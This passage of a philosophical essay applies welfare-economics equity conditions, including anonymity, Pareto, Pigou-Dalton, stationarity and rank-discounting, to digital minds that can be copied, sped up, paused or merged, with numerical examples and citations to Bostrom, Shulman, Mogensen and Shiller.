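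They also adopt two principles against discrimination, under which two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if they are made of different materials (substrate) or came into existence in different ways (ontogeny). The critic thinks the substrate principle has a misleading name, because someone who believes that only biological neurons can produce consciousness can accept it and still deny that any digital mind has interests. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that equal status does not always require equal treatment. For example, a society might limit the voting power of copies so that nobody can win an election by making more of them.

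### A thousand copies at ten times human speed

Economists define their equity conditions over generations. Dubey and Laguzzi, for example, number the generations 1, 2, 3 and so on, and their definitions don't cover an entry in that sequence that can copy itself. A brief search found no published axiomatic treatment of digital minds, though one may exist. The examples and derivations below are therefore new applications of the conditions, except those with a cited source.

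Suppose a company employs 5,000 humans and runs 1,000 copies of one digital mind for a calendar year at ten times human speed. The humans have a welfare level of 6 and the copies have a level of 2, where zero is neutral. A planner could count each copy as one unit, which gives 1,000 units, or count each subjective year of experience, which gives 10,000. If the copies all have exactly the same experiences, the planner could also count them as a single mind.

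| Unit | Number of digital units | Welfare they add | The same, with a critical level of 4 | Average including the humans | Humans' share of the weight under rank-discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1,000 | 2,000 | −2,000 | 5.3 | 37% |
| Experienced year | 10,000 | 20,000 | −20,000 | 3.3 | 0.004% |
| Distinct mind | 1 | 2 | −2 | 6.0 | 99.9% |

The last column applies rank-discounting to individual units, with β = 0.999. Suppose the company can raise welfare by one level either for all the copies or for all the humans. On the total view, helping the humans is five times as good as helping the copies if the planner counts copies, but half as good if the planner counts experienced years.

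Bostrom and Shulman would count experienced years. They hold that running a program twice produces twice as much experience, and that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. Counting only distinct minds has the strange result that hurting a thousand identical copies is no worse than hurting one. If each copy sees a slightly different picture on its screen, the count rises from 1 to 1,000, although their lives have hardly changed. Counting every run is also odd, because some computers perform each calculation twice to catch errors, and a mind on such a machine would count double.

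Mogensen's arguments in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) weaken the case for multiplying a digital mind's welfare by its speed. On one theory, time feels longer when a person's thoughts move faster relative to outside events. This could explain why a driver whose steering failed felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. Mogensen argues that a pain is no worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts move faster relative to the world. Another theory explains felt duration by how finely perception divides time, and he finds that it also gives no reason to think felt duration matters in itself. He acknowledges that he cannot rule out a better theory.

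If he is right, the thousand copies count as 1,000 units rather than 10,000. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Welfare and felt duration*, a commenter argues for the opposite view by imagining two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one in half the time. It seems hard to say what the faster brain misses, since it passes through every state the slower one does. Someone who counts clock time has to answer that the faster brain spends half as long in each state, and that this matters even though neither brain could notice the difference.

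### Swapping welfare between minds

Anonymity requires that swapping the welfare levels of a human and a digital mind leave the future equally good, so it rules out extra weight both for humans as such and for superior minds. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks that the same interest can matter more in a being with higher moral status, and Shulman and Bostrom call a being with more than human status a super-patient. If a super-patient's welfare counts double, a future where it has 7 and a human has 3 scores 17, but swapping their levels lowers the score to 13. A planner who accepts anonymity can therefore allow for super-beneficiaries, which gain more welfare than humans from the same resources, but not for super-patients.

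Anonymity does not determine who gets an entry in the list of welfare levels. Copying a mind at level 5 turns the list (5) into (5, 5), and the condition can't be used to compare lists of different lengths. Suppose two minds at level 5 then merge into one, also at level 5, that remembers both lives. If the merged mind gets one entry, total welfare has halved, although arguably nobody died.

Pausing a digital mind causes a different problem. Suppose a mind has a welfare level of 6 whenever it runs, but runs only every other year. If its welfare is recorded for every calendar year, half of the entries are zeros. A function that gives priority to the worst off would then treat the mind as severely deprived, even though it never experiences low welfare.

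A list of experienced years avoids both difficulties, because it leaves out paused time and doesn't require the planner to know which years belong to the same mind. But it doesn't record early deaths. Ten copies that each get one year of experience before deletion produce the same list as one mind that lives for ten years. Shulman and Bostrom expect companies to have strong economic reasons to erase older minds and install newer ones on the same hardware, and they think that dying young when one could have lived long may be a serious deprivation. To account for this, a planner has to list whole lives and decide when a copy begins a new one.

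### Preferences that are easy to satisfy

Strong Pareto approves changes in which someone gains and nobody loses, so its application to digital minds depends heavily on what counts as a gain. If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, an engineer can raise it by changing what a mind wants. Shulman and Bostrom give the examples of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars and one that wants somebody to press a certain red button at least once.

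Suppose a digital mind with a welfare level of 3 wants company but has none. An engineer rewrites it so that it wants only the fourteen stars. If welfare is preference satisfaction, this raises the mind's welfare to 8, which is an improvement by strong Pareto. If welfare is pleasure, the change helps only if the mind also feels better.

Together with anonymity, the condition can also justify a loss to a human. Suppose a human has 7 and the digital mind has 3. By the argument that ranked (8, 3) above (3, 7), it would be better if the human lost four units, falling to 3, and the digital mind rose to 8 by becoming content with the number of stars.

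The natural response is to stop counting the satisfaction of such preferences as welfare. Some philosophers exclude unreasonable preferences, and others require that the subject endorse the preference or have suitable feelings about it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that engineers could probably meet these requirements, for instance by giving digital minds ordinary desires for friendship and achievement and satisfying them in virtual reality. This case is less troubling than the example of the stars, because a mind with real friendships and feelings about them has a much better claim to welfare.

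The most doubtful cases are systems with preferences but no experiences. The median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 10% chance that a computer system of this kind could have welfare. Bostrom and Shulman think people should try not to create a mind that would probably lead a miserable life, even if the mind itself would approve.

### Equal resources or equal welfare

Shulman and Bostrom worry that if digital minds multiply, a universal basic income paid equally to them and to humans could fall below what a human needs to survive. If the money instead goes wherever it does the most good, it could buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

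The Pigou-Dalton condition protects the humans only weakly. Suppose a planner divides 11 units of resources between one human and one digital mind. The human gets one unit of welfare from each unit of resources, and the digital mind gets ten. In the table, curvature applies to welfare, so a higher η gives more priority to whoever is worse off.

| Rule | Resources for the human | Resources for the digital mind | Welfare of the human | Welfare of the digital mind |
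|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (η = 0) | 0 | 11 | 0 | 110 |
| η = 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| η = 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 55 |
| η = 2 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 8.4 | 26 |
| Only the worse-off counts | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

With two beings, every rule here except the plain sum satisfies Pigou-Dalton. The condition covers only transfers in which no welfare is lost. Moving a unit of resources from the digital mind to the human lowers the digital mind's welfare by ten units and raises the human's by one, so the condition does not apply. A planner who accepts it could still give the human anything from a small fraction of the resources to ten-elevenths of them. An equal split of resources is best at η = 1, where the human's greater need exactly offsets the digital mind's greater efficiency.

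The Arb Research critic objects that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people call this unfair, so a government could pay humans more if they need more. This rebuts the charge of discrimination, but humans would still get a small share of the total if digital minds far outnumbered them. With 1,000 digital minds for each human, a planner who equalizes welfare by giving each human ten times as much as each digital mind still gives humans only about 1% of the total.

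Shulman and Bostrom consider limits on reproduction. They argue that if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would restrict the practice, perhaps by requiring parents to deposit enough money for the child's needs. Similar rules for digital minds would not single them out for being digital.

Pigou-Dalton also requires a common unit of welfare. The critic suggests that all minds capable of pleasure may have the same maximum intensity of pleasure, which would rule out super-beneficiaries who feel more intense pleasure than any human can. But a commenter on the post points out that one being's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as its best pleasure, and another's 40 times. No rescaling can then give both beings the same best, worst and neutral levels. The critic concedes that this probably defeats the simple version of the proposal.

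### Calendar time and experienced time

So far, a generation has meant everyone alive in one period. But minds that run at different speeds can experience very different amounts of time in the same period. Over 30 calendar years, a digital mind running at ten times human speed experiences 300 years. A planner who applies β = 0.6 to every 30 years of experience would, after those 30 calendar years, give a human a weight of 0.6 and the digital mind a weight of 0.006, even though both are alive on the same day.

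Discounting by the calendar avoids this, but the choice of clock also determines what stationarity requires. Suppose society runs at human speed for 50 years and at ten times that speed afterwards. The planner discounts welfare by 1.7% per experienced year and compares 100 units of welfare at one date with 120 units ten calendar years later. In the slow period, the later benefit is worth about 101 of the earlier units, so the planner prefers it. In the fast period, ten calendar years contain a hundred years of experience, so the later benefit is worth about 22.

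Moving both dates by the same number of calendar years reversed the ranking, so stationarity fails in calendar time. It holds if the planner moves the dates by equal amounts of experienced time. If δ is above zero and speeds change, a planner can satisfy stationarity in calendar time or in experienced time, but not both. The conflict disappears when δ = 0.

The extinction hazard per calendar year may rise with the speed of digital society, whatever the planner decides about δ. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and revolutions keep their usual frequency but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. If the hazard is 0.1% for each year that society experiences, and society runs at 1,000 times human speed, its chance of surviving one calendar year is about 37%.

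### Later generations that are mostly digital

Under Hammond Equity for the Future, a sacrifice by the present generation is acceptable if it benefits all later generations and the present generation remains better off than they are. To apply this condition, a planner must compare a generation of humans with later generations that may be largely digital, using a single welfare number for each generation.

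Suppose everyone today is human and has a welfare level of 8. In every later generation, 1% are humans at 4 and 99% are digital minds at 9. The average in later generations is 8.95, above today's 8, so the condition does not apply. Sustainable discounted utilitarianism therefore gives the present generation its usual weight, even though human welfare has permanently halved.

If the later levels are reversed, with humans at 9 and digital minds at 4, the later average is 4.05. Under the condition, a drop from 8 to 5 for everyone alive today is then acceptable if it permanently raises the later average to 4.1, even though later humans are already better off than people today. The present generation could also avoid the comparison by not building the digital minds. The later average would then be 9, and the function would rank this future higher even if all those minds would have had lives worth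 living.

A planner could apply the condition to humans and digital minds separately. That would protect the humans in the first example, but it would conflict with anonymity because the ranking would depend on which kind of being has which welfare level.

### A crowd of badly off minds

Rank-discounting avoids averages if it ranks individuals instead of generations, but then a large number of worse-off individuals can leave everyone else with very little weight. In one version, each step up the ranking lowers a being's weight by one part in a trillion. If all humans have welfare 6 and N digital minds have welfare 1, a unit of welfare for a human then counts for about exp(−N/10¹²) as much as a unit for the worst-off digital mind.

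With 91 billion such minds, Shiller's high figure for 2050, a human has 91% of full weight. With a trillion, the median in Caviola and Saad's survey for ten years after the first digital mind, a human has 37%. With ten trillion, a human has about 1/22,000 of full weight. At that weight, taking one unit from each of 8 billion humans would be justified if it gave one unit each to some 360,000 of the worst-off digital minds. The weight also depends on what the planner counts, since a trillion copies running at ten times human speed count as ten trillion if the planner lists experienced years.

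Some people will think that this is what priority for the worst off should mean, and that nobody should have created so many badly off minds. Whether the function discourages creating them depends on the critical level. With a critical level of zero, 8 billion humans at welfare level 6 score about 48 billion, and adding ten trillion minds at level 1 raises the score to about 1,000 billion. With a critical level of 2, the same addition makes the score far lower.

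A planner can restore the humans' weight by moving β closer to 1. If each place in the ranking lowers a person's weight by one part in a quadrillion, ten trillion badly off minds reduce a human's weight by only 1%. But Asheim and Zuber show that the function approaches critical-level utilitarianism as β approaches 1. Their later paper *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (2018) describes the opposite dangers of letting a single worst-off person decide everything and letting a large enough number of better-off people do so. Rank-discounting lies between them for a given population, but copying changes the population. Copying every member of two lists can reverse their ranking, as with (3, 7) and (4, 5), and with digital minds someone could actually do this.

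### Weighting by the chance of moral status

Nobody knows how to tell whether a given computer system has welfare. A planner can treat this uncertainty like the chance of extinction and multiply the system's welfare by the probability p that it has any. If p is 1%, a trillion systems count as much as ten billion humans at the same welfare level.

Weighting a digital system's welfare by the probability p that it has morally relevant welfare seems to violate anonymity, which requires that swapping two individuals' welfare levels not change the score. With p = 50%, a human at welfare level 3 and a system at 7 score 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.5, while a human at 7 and a system at 3 score 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 8.5. But this difference comes only from a probability, as with discounting future welfare for the risk of extinction.

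It is harder to say where p should come from. Shiller scores systems for how mind-like they appear, and his imagined virtual friend gets 0.87 out of 1. This score measures observable traits, and he does not offer it as a probability of welfare. If regulators used it as one, a company could raise the moral weight assigned to its product by giving the product a more consistent personality.

Weighting each system separately also goes wrong when the systems share a design. Suppose there are ten trillion badly off systems, each with a 10% chance of having welfare. If the planner counts them as one trillion, rank-discounting leaves a human with 37% of full weight. But copies of one program probably all have welfare or all lack it. Humans therefore have a 90% chance of keeping their full weight and a 10% chance of keeping almost none, so their average weight is about 90%. The planner should therefore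 score each possible future as a whole and average the scores. If the planner simply adds up welfare without discounting by rank, the two methods give the same result.

A further objection is that, with enough copies, the systems outweigh humanity in a sum for any p above zero. Shulman and Bostrom note that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would give all resources to super-beneficiaries even if this was unlikely to be the best use of them. They find it more plausible to reserve some resources for existing humans. This precaution is sensible, but a planner who maximizes the expected sum would reject it, so it needs a separate justification.

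The expected value can also hide how much is at stake. Suppose a planner is sure that a new kind of system would have welfare, but gives a 60% chance that its lifetime welfare would be +2 and a 40% chance that it would be −3. The expected welfare is zero, so on the total view it makes no difference whether anyone builds a trillion of them. If researchers could find out first, and a company built the trillion systems only if their lives would be good, the expected gain would be 1.2 trillion units.
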